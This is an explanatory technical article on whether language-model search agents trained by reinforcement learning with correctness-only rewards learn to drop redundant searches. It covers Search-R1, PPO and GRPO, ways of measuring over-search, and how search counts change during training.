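# Do search agents trained only on correct answers learn to stop searching needlessly?

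## Search agents and training by correct answers

A search agent is a language model that uses a search engine while it works on a question. It reasons in text, writes a query, reads the results, and then either writes another query or gives its answer. Earlier systems mostly followed a fixed pipeline called retrieval-augmented generation. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this pipeline as typically retrieving once and generating once. A search agent can instead skip the search, or reword a query that returned nothing useful and try again.

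Developers can teach a model to use that freedom by showing it worked examples, but these are expensive to write. The alternative is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many questions, a program scores each attempt, and a training algorithm makes the steps in high-scoring attempts more likely. The simplest score depends only on the final answer and is called a correctness-only reward, or outcome reward. It doesn't penalize searches, so it isn't obvious that an agent trained this way would stop making unnecessary ones.

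### One question, two searches

In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) print several complete attempts by an agent they trained. One answers the question "Where is the company that distributed XXXTentacion's single 'Revenge' based?" The agent first reasons that it needs to find the company. It searches for the single's title and the words "distributed company", and the search engine returns an encyclopedia entry on the rapper's mixtape of the same name, which Empire Distribution released in May 2017. The agent doesn't mention that the entry is about a mixtape rather than the single. It notes the company's name, writes that it now needs the location, and searches for "Empire Distribution location". The second entry puts the headquarters in San Francisco. The agent answers "San Francisco, California", which matches the reference answer.

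A question like this, which needs facts from two or more documents, is called a multi-hop question. The agent could not have written the second query before reading the first result, unless it already remembered who distributed the record. The whole attempt, from the first token (a word or piece of a word) to the final answer, is called a rollout and includes the text the search engine returned.

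### The Search-R1 recipe

Search-R1, which appeared in March 2025, extends the training method behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) taught that model to solve mathematics and coding problems by rewarding right answers, without human-written solutions to imitate. For Search-R1, Jin and colleagues added a search engine and applied the method to Qwen2.5, a family of open models, at sizes of 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

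Every rollout begins with the same short prompt, which requires the model to reason between thinking tags each time it gets new information. If the model finds that it lacks some knowledge, it can put a query between search tags. When it needs nothing further, it can put its answer between answer tags. The prompt also includes the line "You can search as many times as you want."

The model then writes until it closes a search tag or an answer tag. After a search tag, the software extracts the query, runs the search and pastes the top three passages into the text between information tags, and the model continues writing. If the model stops without a usable query or answer, the software appends an instruction to rethink, and the failed attempt still counts as an action. The rollout ends when the model answers or reaches the search limit, which Jin and colleagues set at four actions. Some of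 their printed rollouts contain four searches and then an answer, so in practice the limit seems to allow an answer after the fourth search.

The search engine covers a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and uses E5, a model that matches queries to passages by meaning instead of by shared words. This setup has become fairly standard. *Model What Matters* (October 2026) still uses 2018 Wikipedia, an E5 retriever and the top three passages, with a limit of five turns.

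After a rollout, a program compares the answer with the reference answer. The reward, called exact match, is 1 if the two strings agree and 0 if they don't. This takes little compute but is fairly crude. In another of the printed rollouts, the question asks for the title of the band Weezer's debut album. The agent finds the right page with its first search, reads that the album is self-titled and often called "The Blue Album", and answers "Weezer". The reference answer is "The Blue Album", so the reward is 0, and training treats that single well-aimed search as part of a failed rollout.

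DeepSeek-R1-Zero also earned a format reward for putting its reasoning inside the right tags, which Search-R1 leaves out. In a follow-up two months later, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) found that restoring this reward helped some models a good deal, raising the average score of a 3-billion-parameter base model from 0.303 to 0.389. With a format reward, the total reward no longer depends only on correctness, but it still doesn't depend on the number of searches, so a correct, well-formatted rollout earns the same reward with four searches as with one.

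Finally, Search-R1 masks the retrieved text, computing the training signal only over the tokens the model wrote, including its reasoning and queries. The model still reads the retrieved text. Much of a rollout consists of Wikipedia passages, and training on them would adjust the model's probability of producing their sentences, which has little to do with searching or answering well. With masking, the 7-billion-parameter base model reached an average exact-match score of 0.431 over seven test sets, compared with 0.343 without it.

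That 0.431 compares with 0.304 for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation using the same search engine, and 0.276 for a model trained with similar reinforcement learning but no search. Searching raises the reward on these questions, often by a lot, so any pressure to search less has to work against that gain.

### The objective, PPO and GRPO

Formally, training looks for the model weights $\theta$ that maximise

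$$\mathrm{E}\,[\,r(q,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $q$ is a training question, $y$ is the rollout that the model $\pi_\theta$ and the search engine produce together, $r$ is the exact-match reward, and $\mathrm{E}$ is the average over questions and rollouts. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty that grows as the model's behaviour drifts from that of a frozen reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Its weight $\beta$ is 0.001 in Search-R1, so the penalty is weak. Neither term contains the number of searches.

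Training can't compute this maximum directly, so it repeatedly generates a batch of rollouts and adjusts the model slightly. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on the advantage, which is how much better a rollout scored than expected. A positive advantage makes the rollout's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

PPO, short for proximal policy optimization, is the default algorithm in Search-R1. It comes from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, who wanted to reuse each batch for several updates without wrecking the model. For each token $y_t$ that the model wrote, PPO maximises

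$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big),$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\rho_t$ is the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated the batch. With $\epsilon=0.2$, as in Search-R1, a token with positive advantage and an old probability of 10% gains nothing further once its probability passes 12%. In simulated robotics tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured a normalised score of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no restraint at all.

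PPO estimates the expected score with a second network, which is trained to predict the eventual reward from the text so far. Reinforcement learning often uses a discount factor, which shrinks rewards that arrive later and so favours quicker routes to the same result. Search-R1 sets this factor to 1, which means no discount, so a right answer is worth the same after four searches as after one.

GRPO, group relative policy optimization, is the algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used. It keeps the clipping and drops the second network. For each question it samples a group of $G$ rollouts (five in Search-R1, sixteen in DeepSeek-R1-Zero) and grades each against the others:

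$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose three of five rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.49, so each right rollout gets an advantage of about +0.82 and each wrong one about −1.22. Every token the model wrote in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage, whether it is part of the query that found the answer or one that found nothing. If all five are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

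In the Search-R1 experiments GRPO learned faster, but its reward collapsed after many steps while PPO stayed stable. Later work uses both.

### The test questions

Search-R1 trains on the combined training questions of NQ and HotpotQA and reports scores on seven question collections. Papers throughout this literature use the same seven. The sizes below come from *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), and most of the descriptions follow *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026).

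| Test set | Questions | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (NQ) | 3,610 | single-hop | real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia |
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | single-hop | trivia questions with separately collected evidence |
| PopQA | 14,267 | single-hop | facts from the Wikidata database, many about obscure subjects |
| HotpotQA | 7,405 | multi-hop | crowd workers' questions about pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs |
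| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12,576 | multi-hop | questions that combine Wikidata and Wikipedia |
| MuSiQue | 2,417 | multi-hop | chains of two to four simpler questions |
| Bamboogle | 125 | multi-hop | hand-written two-hop questions |

PopQA helps separate what a model remembers from what it must look up. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which introduced PopQA, measured each subject's popularity by Wikipedia page views and found that retrieval helps greatly on obscure subjects, where a model's memory is weakest. For famous subjects, searching may be unnecessary.

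Hops are only a rough guide to how many searches a question needs. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of asking when Radiohead's singer and songwriter was born, which requires identifying Thom Yorke and then finding his birthday. A model that already knows the name can skip the first step. The collection also labels 18,089 of its training questions, about a fifth, as mostly single-hop, and 92% of a hand-checked sample of its harder development questions were multi-hop. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) is stricter. It uses pairs of simple questions in which one step critically depends on information from the other, to block the shortcuts that earlier collections allowed.

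According to *Beyond the limitation of a single query* (2025), Bamboogle excludes questions that a simple web search could answer. It should therefore be a good test of repeated searching, but it has only 125 questions. At a score around 43%, the standard error is more than four percentage points, so small differences in score mean very little.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) presents 466 questions for general assistants that browse the web, handle files and use other tools. Many papers use a text-only subset of 103 questions. *ReThinker* (2026) reports that 39 of these take a person fewer than five steps, 52 take five to ten, and 12 take more than ten. Tool calls on GAIA can include calculations and page visits as well as searches, so their count is weaker evidence about searching than a count on the other seven sets.

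### What the reward leaves out

Even when a search doesn't make the answer worse, the agent has to wait for the results before it can continue, and commercial search services usually charge by the query. Each search also lengthens the context, the text that the model must process at every later step. In Search-R1, a search can add up to 500 tokens of retrieved passages, which is also the maximum length of a response.

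Good figures for the price of search alone are hard to find, but the cost of whole agent runs varies widely. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an agent built on OpenAI's o4-mini scored 58.2% on GAIA's 165 public validation questions for $73, while another, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and different agent software, scored 57.6% for $1,686. Those totals include model prices and everything else the agents did, as well as search.

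A correctness-only reward accounts for none of these drawbacks. If two correct rollouts in the same GRPO group use one search and four searches, both earn 1 and get the same advantage, so training reinforces the three extra queries along with the useful one. *CRISP* (2026) makes this objection to standard training before proposing a reward that penalises redundant steps, and *SAAS* (2026) attributes a "severe search burden" to correctness-only GRPO. In Search-R1, the number of searches rose during training. Similarly, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning, which did not involve search, grew steadily longer under a reward with no term for length.

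Training only on correct answers may still discourage some needless searches. A needless search uses up one of a limited number of actions and adds text that may mislead the agent. When Jin and colleagues trained with five passages per search instead of three, the average score fell from 0.431 to 0.400, and they suspect that irrelevant passages were part of the cause. If a needless search turns a right answer into a wrong one, the reward drops, and training can then make such searches less likely.

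Many wasted searches probably do no such damage. Asked for the birthplace of the singer behind the perfume Curious, the trained agent identified Britney Spears with its first search and found her birthplace, McComb, Mississippi, with its second. It then searched for the location of McComb, Mississippi, and gave the answer it already had. It would have earned the same reward without this third search, which Jin and colleagues describe as self-verification. They remark that the agent had enough information after the second.

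## What makes a search redundant

The third search in the Britney Spears rollout is an easy case, because the agent already had the answer in front of it. Most cases need a more careful definition. A search is redundant if the agent could have skipped it without making its answer less likely to be correct or less well supported. If $h$ stands for everything in the rollout before the search, the first condition is

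$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid h,\text{skip})\;\ge\;\Pr(\text{correct}\mid h,\text{search}),$$

and the second is that the answer would rest on evidence at least as good.

These probabilities depend on the model as well as the question. In a training run that *SAAS* describes, the share of questions the agent could answer with search switched off rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. A search that was necessary early in training can therefore be redundant later.

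Over-search means searching when the model already has what it needs, from memory or from earlier results. Under-search means answering without a needed search. One rollout can contain both, as when the agent looks up a capital city it knows and then guesses a birth date it doesn't. A search can also be redundant without being an over-search, if the agent lacks a fact but sends a query that has no chance of finding it.

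Redundant searches come in four kinds:

- **The model already knew the answer.** It looks up something it could have recalled reliably.
- **The query repeats an earlier one.** Against a fixed copy of Wikipedia, the same query should return the same passages.
- **The results add nothing new.** The query may be original, but the passages are irrelevant or restate what the agent has read.
- **One lookup became several.** The agent searches separately for a company's founder, founding year and headquarters when one query would have returned all three.

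Testing searches one at a time, by asking whether the agent could have skipped each one, can miscount the redundant searches. If an agent uses three searches to find facts that a single better query would have returned, the test undercounts, because the agent used a fact from each search and couldn't have skipped any of them. The test can also overcount when two searches return the same fact, because the agent could have skipped either one but not both.

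### Hard cases

*Search Wisely* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines over-search as a search step whose answer the model could have derived from its own knowledge and the preceding steps, so a search that confirms a correct memory is always over-search. But these models are often wrong when they don't search. On four multi-hop test sets, 34% of the steps that Search-R1 took without searching contained an error, as did 63% of those taken by R1-Searcher, another agent trained by reinforcement learning.

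A search can then be worthwhile even if it usually doesn't change the answer. Imagine a model that would answer 70 of 100 questions correctly from memory and 95 with a search. About 70 of those searches would look needless in hindsight. But the agent can't tell beforehand which memories are right, so it can't skip only those searches, and skipping all 100 would lose 25 correct answers. The definition above compares the chances before the search, so a search that is needless only in hindsight isn't redundant.

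A failed query can also be useful. *CRISP* uses a language model to label the steps that support a final answer, and its prompt excludes steps that only rule out a wrong option. That makes sense if the aim is to find supporting evidence. But suppose a question could refer to either of two films with the same title, and a search shows that one came out in the wrong year. The evidence for the final answer may not include that result, but without it the agent would have had to guess between the films, so the search was necessary. Repeating a failed query in slightly different words is usually unnecessary.

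Another source for a disputed claim is similar. If two pages give different birth years, a third may settle which is right, and even if the agent keeps its original answer, that answer is better supported. But a third page copied from the first adds very little. Exact match and most of the measures below don't capture this difference.

### Ways of measuring it

The simplest measure of redundancy is the number of searches, which doesn't distinguish useful searches from useless ones. *NoteVQA* (2026) ran a large Qwen model on questions about images, with and without retrieval tools. The model averaged 6.91 searches on questions where searching helped and 7.11 on questions where it hurt.

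Comparing the number of searches with the number of hops is only slightly better. Wu and colleagues' *Search Wisely* found that Search-R1 made more searches than there were hops on 51.2% of MuSiQue questions, which they take as a strong sign of over-search. But Search-R1 answered only about 17% of those questions correctly, compared with 31% where the two numbers matched, so many of the extra searches may have been attempts to recover from an earlier failure.

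Duplicate queries are easier to identify. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) treats a tool call as a near-duplicate if it uses the same tool as an earlier call and the two calls overlap by at least 80% in their inputs and 90% in their outputs. Overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens across both. This rule misses rewordings such as "Empire Distribution location" and "where is Empire Distribution headquartered", which share only two of their six distinct words. It can also flag repeats that may be sensible, such as retrying a live web search after a temporary error.

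Another approach is to switch search off and see whether the model still gets the answer. *SAAS* does this for whole questions, and during training it labels a question as not needing search if at least two of four attempts without search succeed. A model can pass this test by luck, since one with a 30% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 35% of the time. The test also can't identify an unnecessary search within a question that needs some searching.

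In *Search Wisely*, Wu and colleagues withheld one search at a time. They cut off the rollout just before a search, added a sentence saying the model would rely on its own knowledge, and had it answer the query. A second model then checked whether this answer matched the one the agent had reached by searching. The answers matched for 27.7% of Search-R1's searches and 20.2% of R1-Searcher's.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later criticised this method in *HiPRAG* because the added sentence can conflict with the agent's earlier reasoning and produce poor answers. They instead give the model the query as a standalone question, which is faster but leaves out the earlier results. If the agent had already read where Empire Distribution was based and searched for it again, the standalone test would miss the redundancy unless the model also knew the location from memory.

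The two methods give very different rates:

| Test | Agent | Searches counted as redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier text kept, Wu and colleagues, *Search Wisely* | Search-R1, 7B | 27.7% |
| Query alone, Wu and colleagues, *HiPRAG* | 7B agent trained without the efficiency bonus | 5.2% |
| Query alone, Wu and colleagues, *HiPRAG* | HiPRAG, 7B | 2.3% |
| Query alone, *SAAS* | Search-R1, 7B | 18.9% |
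| Query alone, *SAAS* | HiPRAG, 7B | 19.5% |

The abstract of *HiPRAG* compares its 2.3% rate with "over 27%" for earlier agents, but those figures come from different tests. The rate fell from 5.2% to 2.3% on HiPRAG's own test, and *SAAS* measured a HiPRAG agent at 19.5%, supposedly using the same method. The test sets and judging models also differ. Comparing agents within one study is safer than treating any of these numbers as the true rate.

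Under-search is also hard to measure. *Search Wisely* and *HiPRAG* both count a step without a search as under-search if its content is wrong, so their counts include some reasoning mistakes that no search would have fixed. *MetaRAG* (2026) is closer to the definition because it uses a judge model to assess whether the agent answered too early given the evidence it had.

Another kind of measure compares several rollouts on the same question. For questions that need searching, *SAAS* takes the smallest number of searches in any correct rollout and counts searches beyond that number as excess. If the correct rollouts use two, three and four searches, their excesses are zero, one and two. But if all of them contain the same useless search, the minimum includes it too, so it isn't counted as excess. A lucky guess after one search would lower the minimum and make careful rollouts look wasteful.

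*BranPO* (2026) tests removal more directly. It takes correct rollouts that are longer than the average correct one, goes back to the model's second-to-last response, and generates a different continuation. If the new continuation reaches the right answer in fewer steps, the extra step in the original counts as redundant. This is close to the definition, but one success shows only that the model can succeed without the step, not that it is as likely to succeed. The method examines only the end of the rollout.

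Human labels avoid some of these problems. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested six open models on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents in which people had marked those relevant to each question. They counted a search as adding evidence if it returned a marked document that no earlier search had returned. The great majority of the models' searches added none. That share isn't a redundancy rate, because a search may rule out a wrong candidate without returning a new marked document.

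### The CARE-PO diagnosis

Ye and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of waste. They used a judge model, a second language model that reads a rollout and labels its steps, on 221 GAIA rollouts from Qwen3.5 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. They had not yet trained these models to save tool calls, which include page fetches, Python runs and file reads as well as searches.

The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, labelled a call removable if the agent could have skipped it or merged it with a neighbouring call without breaking the chain of evidence for the answer. It found at least one removable call in 183 rollouts (82.8%), and those rollouts averaged 5.7 removable calls each. Overall, 68.0% of calls were removable. The larger model did only slightly better, with removable calls in 80.2% of its rollouts compared with 85.7% for the smaller model.

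In one rollout that ended with a correct answer, the 27B model's first search found the trial the question was about, and its second call fetched the page. It then made 13 more calls. Seven of them searched again for the same trial identifier, and three ran Python to look for the right field name in the same data.

Ye and colleagues grouped the waste into three forms. The percentages in the middle column are shares of the 183 rollouts with a removable call, and one rollout can appear in several rows.

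| Form of waste | Rollouts | Wrong answers in those rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing: irrelevant exploration, excessive checking, split lookups | 166 (90.7%) | 42.2% |
| Calls that repeat an earlier one | 116 (63.4%) | 68.1% |
| Evidence gaps: the agent ignores a useful clue and searches elsewhere | 76 (41.5%) | 73.7% |

An agent can fail to get the evidence it needs by skipping a useful action as well as by wasting calls. In one rollout by the 9B model, a link to a useful World Bank table appeared in the results of six calls, but the agent never opened it. The agent used all 20 of its allowed calls, only five of which advanced the task, and never gave an answer.

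The most common form thus went with the fewest wrong answers. The table can't show that repeats or evidence gaps cause more errors, since hard questions probably lead to both long, repetitive searches and wrong answers. Repeats could plausibly cause errors, because an agent stuck in a loop can run out of calls before it answers. Excessive checking often just costs money. If this pattern holds for searches alone, a reward based only on correctness will do the least to discourage the most common kind of waste.

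### How far to trust a judge model

Ye and colleagues checked their judge against the near-duplicate rule. In a separate set of 7,964 calls, made by the 9B model before and after training, the rule flagged 1,307. The judge had marked 99.8% of these as removable, which is good evidence that it recognises obvious repeats. But the flagged calls were only 16% of the set, while the judge marked 61.0% of the untrained model's calls as removable, so the check did not cover a large part of the judge's labelling.

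For that set, the judge also had the correct answer and the whole rollout, which the agent doesn't have when it decides whether to search. With that information, the judge can easily dismiss a reasonable check as unnecessary, so its rates probably overstate redundancy as defined here.

*CRISP* provides two stronger checks. The first tested a much larger judge, which works backward from the final answer, on correct rollouts for questions with marked evidence documents. About 98% of the steps the judge labeled critical had returned one of those documents. On average, the full rollouts contained 84% of the marked documents and the critical steps alone contained 80%, so the judge discarded a little relevant evidence. A 9B judge without special training produced a usable list of critical steps for only 38.7% of rollouts, but it did about as well as the larger judge after training on that judge's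 labels.

The second check tested the trained 9B judge's labels on 100 rollouts for difficult exam questions, where the agent could also browse and run code. With the final answer removed, the agent scored 35% when it continued from the full history, 33% from the critical steps alone, and 27% from the redundant steps alone. We would expect this order if the labels are meaningful, but the gap between critical and redundant steps is only six questions. Without a comparison that started from an empty history, it's also hard to know whether the supposedly redundant steps helped.

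Judge labels therefore seem reasonable for finding obvious repeats and for comparing agents when the judge and its instructions stay the same. A figure like 68.0% is much less certain as an absolute rate, especially since "removable" includes calls that the agent could have merged but not dropped.

### Why a lower search count is not enough

An agent that searches less can still waste a larger share of its searches. *SAAS* compares Search-R1 with an agent trained to imitate its own correct rollouts, both with 7 billion parameters. The imitation-trained agent searched more (1.56 times per question against 1.25), but a smaller share of its searches were redundant (14.8% against 18.9%). Multiplying the counts by the shares gives both agents slightly more than 0.2 redundant searches per question. Most of the extra searches counted as useful under the test, and the imitation-trained agent was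 also more accurate (45.7% against 42.9%).

When an agent searches less, some of the searches it drops may have been necessary. Ye and colleagues used a reward that penalized calls as well as rewarding correct answers, which cut the 9B model's average on GAIA from 8.26 calls to 3.42. Their judge classed 21% of the eliminated calls as necessary, or about one per question. The success rate barely changed, from 40.2% to 39.8%, so either the judge classed too many calls as necessary or improvements elsewhere made up for the loss.

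A lower over-search rate can come with more under-search. In *HiPRAG*, Wu and colleagues rewarded a 3B agent only for avoiding over-search. Its over-search rate fell from 6.1% to 4.9%, but its error rate in steps without a search rose from 47.5% to 52.7%.

Many papers report only turns, but some agents send several queries in one turn. An agent could halve its turns by sending queries in pairs, without dropping any redundant ones. In Liu and Zhu's comparison, the open model gpt-oss-120b made 1.6 times as many queries as GLM 5.1 but took 3.0 times as many turns, because GLM 5.1 sent almost two queries at a time.

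## Whether search counts fall during training

Papers on search agents usually report how often the agent searches as training goes on. For text-search agents rewarded for correct answers, this number has mostly risen or levelled off. The clearest fall comes from an agent that uses image tools to read charts, and later work gives some reasons to doubt that such falls mean an agent has become more efficient.

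A rise in the search count means that the agent added more searches than it cut. It doesn't prove that training left every needless search in place, because an agent can search more overall while making fewer needless searches.

### Response length and search count

The number of valid searches rose as Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 from the 7-billion-parameter base model. During the first 100 training steps, responses became much shorter and the reward rose slightly. After that, response length and reward both climbed.

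Jin and colleagues attribute the early drop in response length to the base model dropping filler words, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent was learning to search less. They attribute the later growth to more frequent searching, because retrieved passages count towards the length. An agent could therefore cut 500 tokens of filler, add a search, and produce a response of the same length.

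Part of the rise could also come from better formatting, because only valid searches are counted and a base model that hasn't learned the search tags may try to search and fail. Formatting probably explains less of the growth later in training, once the agent has learned the tags.

*ReSearch* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured response length without the retrieved passages and found a similar pattern in models with 32 billion parameters. Responses became shorter over the first 20 steps and started growing again after about step 60, while the number of searches grew throughout. Chen and colleagues suggest that responses became shorter because these larger models began by writing long answers from memory and then came to rely more on search.

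Responses can also get longer without extra searching. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, retrained Search-R1 with its original prompt and saw a surge in repeated thinking tags. This was part of a training collapse, in which a model's output degenerates and its score falls. In one rollout, the collapsed agent was asked when the first Curious George book came out. It searched once, found "1941", and then repeatedly wrote that year between thinking tags.

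### Two agents trained on multi-hop questions

*ReSearch* provides a second test of a reward with no charge for searching. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 19,938 questions from MuSiQue, using GRPO. They scored answers by F1, which gives partial credit for shared words:

$$\mathrm{F1}=\frac{2\times\text{words in common}}{\text{words in answer}+\text{words in reference}}.$$

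If the reference answer is "San Francisco, California" and the agent answers "San Francisco", F1 is 0.8 and exact match is 0. An answer that shares no words with the reference still earns 0.1 if the rollout follows the required format. Neither part of this reward depends on the number of searches.

Search counts grew throughout training at both model sizes, even though the reward rose more slowly after the first 20 steps. Some of the later searches may still have helped, since the reward was still rising and MuSiQue questions need two to four facts. The finished 7B instruct model (a version already trained to follow instructions) scored 22.3% on MuSiQue by exact match, compared with 6.2% for ordinary retrieval-augmented generation.

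In one rollout from the 32B instruct model's training, the agent had to find the country where a politician's party operates. Its first search returned a different man with a similar name. It noticed the mistake, added "political party" to the query, and eventually reached the right answer. An agent that learns to recover from failed queries this way will search more, and some of the extra searches will be necessary.

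*R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model in two stages. The first stage uses 350 questions and gives the model 0.5 for searching at least once and 0.5 for correct formatting, whether or not its answer is right. The second stage removes the search reward and rewards the answer's F1 score, with a penalty of 2 for bad formatting. Although the second stage doesn't penalize searches, it starts from a model that was rewarded for searching, so its search counts are weaker evidence about what a correctness-only reward would produce.

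When Song and colleagues skipped the first stage for Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the model answered directly and never searched. This is an exception among text-search agents, whose search counts generally rise, and the reward didn't penalize searches. Song and colleagues list it among the problems they had to fix. It looks like zero-call collapse, a training failure in which a model stops calling its tools, but their description doesn't make clear whether the model stopped searching or never properly started.

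The training questions also affected the number of searches. Song and colleagues replaced their hardest questions, which an untrained model needed more than 20 attempts to answer correctly, with questions that took 10 to 20 attempts. The resulting agent searched less and averaged 58.8% over three test sets, compared with 60.8% for the agent trained on the original questions. The lower search count may not have caused the lower score, because the two agents learned from different questions.

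Agents that do longer research on the live web need the same check for extra terms in the reward. *Fathom-Search-4B*, for example, presents a 4-billion-parameter web agent whose reward labels each tool call as exploration, verification or redundant. A fall in that agent's tool calls could come from this labelling, so it wouldn't show the effect of rewarding correct answers alone.

### PPO, GRPO and the search limit

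A set of retraining runs from May 2026 covers many more versions of the Search-R1 recipe. The runs used PPO or GRPO to train base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each run used either NQ or HotpotQA, while the original recipe combined them. That makes 16 combinations, and further runs tested other changes, such as deliberately broken search engines.

The main runs allowed four turns, leaving room for three searches before the answer. In PPO runs, search counts generally rose towards this limit. Two 7B agents trained on NQ exceeded it, peaking at about four searches, which was possible because the software allowed more than one search tag per turn. NQ questions are single-hop, so the rise is hard to explain by a need to chain many facts together.

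Most GRPO runs levelled off below two searches. The 3B base models stayed at about one search with GRPO, and also averaged about one with PPO at their best-scoring checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). The algorithm therefore seems to matter less when the model is too weak to learn to search repeatedly.

The agents didn't always score best when they searched most. The two 7B agents that peaked at about four searches averaged between 1.5 and 2.6 at their best-scoring checkpoints, depending on the type of test question. This doesn't show that the extra searches were harmless, because the agents may already have been deteriorating when their search counts peaked.

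Most runs eventually collapsed. The models stopped producing usable search tags, their search counts dropped to zero, and their scores fell. Someone who compared only the first and last search counts could mistake this for a large gain in efficiency.

Chen and colleagues also used GRPO, but their agents kept adding searches, so the growth under PPO and the plateau under GRPO don't reflect a general rule about the two algorithms. Their training questions were harder, their search engine returned five passages instead of three, and their largest models had 32 billion parameters. The retraining runs also suggest that the training questions matter, since on every test set, agents trained on HotpotQA made about 0.2 more searches than those trained on NQ.

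### The same accuracy with fewer searches

Xu and colleagues added a third algorithm, REINFORCE, to the comparison. It dates from 1992 and makes a rollout's actions more or less likely according to the reward that followed, without PPO's second network. They trained Qwen2.5 models for 600 steps with each algorithm, using exact match as the reward and the same questions and search engine as Search-R1. Unlike Search-R1's prompt, theirs let the agent search or answer without writing out its reasoning first.

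The results for the 7B model were:

| Algorithm | Searches, single-hop | Searches, multi-hop | Accuracy, seven test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1.02 | 1.68 | 0.425 |
| GRPO | 1.03 | 1.84 | 0.422 |
| PPO | 1.96 | 1.98 | 0.422 |

The accuracy column is the plain average of the seven scores that Xu and colleagues report. Their overall figures are 0.437 for REINFORCE, 0.433 for GRPO and 0.422 for PPO, and they conclude that REINFORCE is the most accurate. But these figures seem to mix two kinds of average. The REINFORCE and GRPO figures are midpoints between the single-hop and multi-hop averages, while PPO's is the plain average. When all three use the plain average, REINFORCE's lead over PPO shrinks from 0.015 to 0.003, which is too small to mean much.

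On single-hop questions, the PPO and REINFORCE agents both averaged 0.520 in accuracy, but the PPO agent made almost twice as many searches, so many of its second searches were probably redundant. It also searched about as often on single-hop questions as on multi-hop ones, whereas the other two agents searched less on the easier single-hop questions.

REINFORCE had a clear lead with the 3B model, scoring 0.328 against 0.297 for PPO. But all three 3B agents searched exactly once per question on every test set, so the higher score did not come from searching less.

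Xu and colleagues suggest that PPO searches more because its second network estimates the value of searches poorly and fails to discourage redundant ones. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because PPO generated one rollout per question while the other two algorithms generated five. Xu and colleagues also credit REINFORCE's efficiency to the lack of a baseline, meaning an expected score to compare each rollout with. But when they describe their training settings, they say that REINFORCE used its five rollouts to estimate a baseline.

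The comparison between GRPO and REINFORCE resembles an earlier result in *R1-Searcher*, where GRPO led to more searches than Reinforce++, a later relative of REINFORCE, with almost identical average scores (59.0% and 58.9%). In these experiments, two agents could earn similar rewards while searching different amounts. These results don't show that REINFORCE made an agent search less as training went on, because an agent that finishes at 1.4 searches may have started at one.

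Xu and colleagues' final agent, Search-R1++, isn't a clean test of correctness-only training. Its reward is the F1 score, minus 0.1 if the agent doesn't search and another 0.1 if it doesn't answer. The penalty for not searching directly discourages the agent from relying on memory. The penalty for not answering was meant to prevent a collapse in which agents trained on F1 stopped giving answers.

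### A large fall with image tools

Su, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *OPENTHINKIMG* that their agent called tools less often as training went on. The agent answers questions about charts and doesn't use a search engine, but it can call image tools that read text, locate points, draw reference lines or enlarge part of the picture.

They began with Qwen2-VL, a 2-billion-parameter model that accepts images and text. They first trained it to imitate 1,471 worked examples with tool calls and an equal number that reasoned in text alone, then ran 500 steps of GRPO on 14,501 chart questions. The reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They also mention intermediate tool outputs when describing the algorithm, but the reward formula includes only the answer.

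At the start of reinforcement learning, the agent made about 0.63 tool calls per question. By steps 250 to 300 the rate had fallen to between 0.10 and 0.12, where it stayed. Accuracy on 1,000 test questions rose from 45.67% after the imitation stage to 59.39% after reinforcement learning. As tool use fell, the agent's responses again grew longer, from about 66 tokens to between 83 and 86.

Su and colleagues interpret the fall as learned efficiency. They think the agent came to use tools mainly when a call offered a clear way to earn a higher reward, and that training implicitly penalised superfluous calls. The rise in accuracy makes this more believable, because we might expect accuracy to suffer if the agent had dropped calls it needed.

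But accuracy can rise even if the model drops some useful tool calls, because it is also getting better at reading charts without tools. Su and colleagues trained a comparison agent with reinforcement learning but did not show it the images and other results that the tools produce. It reached 51.63% accuracy, about six points above the imitation stage. Better reasoning in text could therefore explain part of the full agent's gain and hide losses from abandoned tool calls.

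Selective tool use also probably doesn't explain all of the remaining 7.76-point gap. At 0.12 calls per question, at least 88% of rollouts contain no call. If the call rate were the same on the test questions, tools would have to correct wrong answers on nearly two thirds of the questions where the agent used them. This is possible, but some of the gap seems more likely to have come from other effects of training with tools. Switching the tools off after training and checking which answers changed would help separate these explanations.

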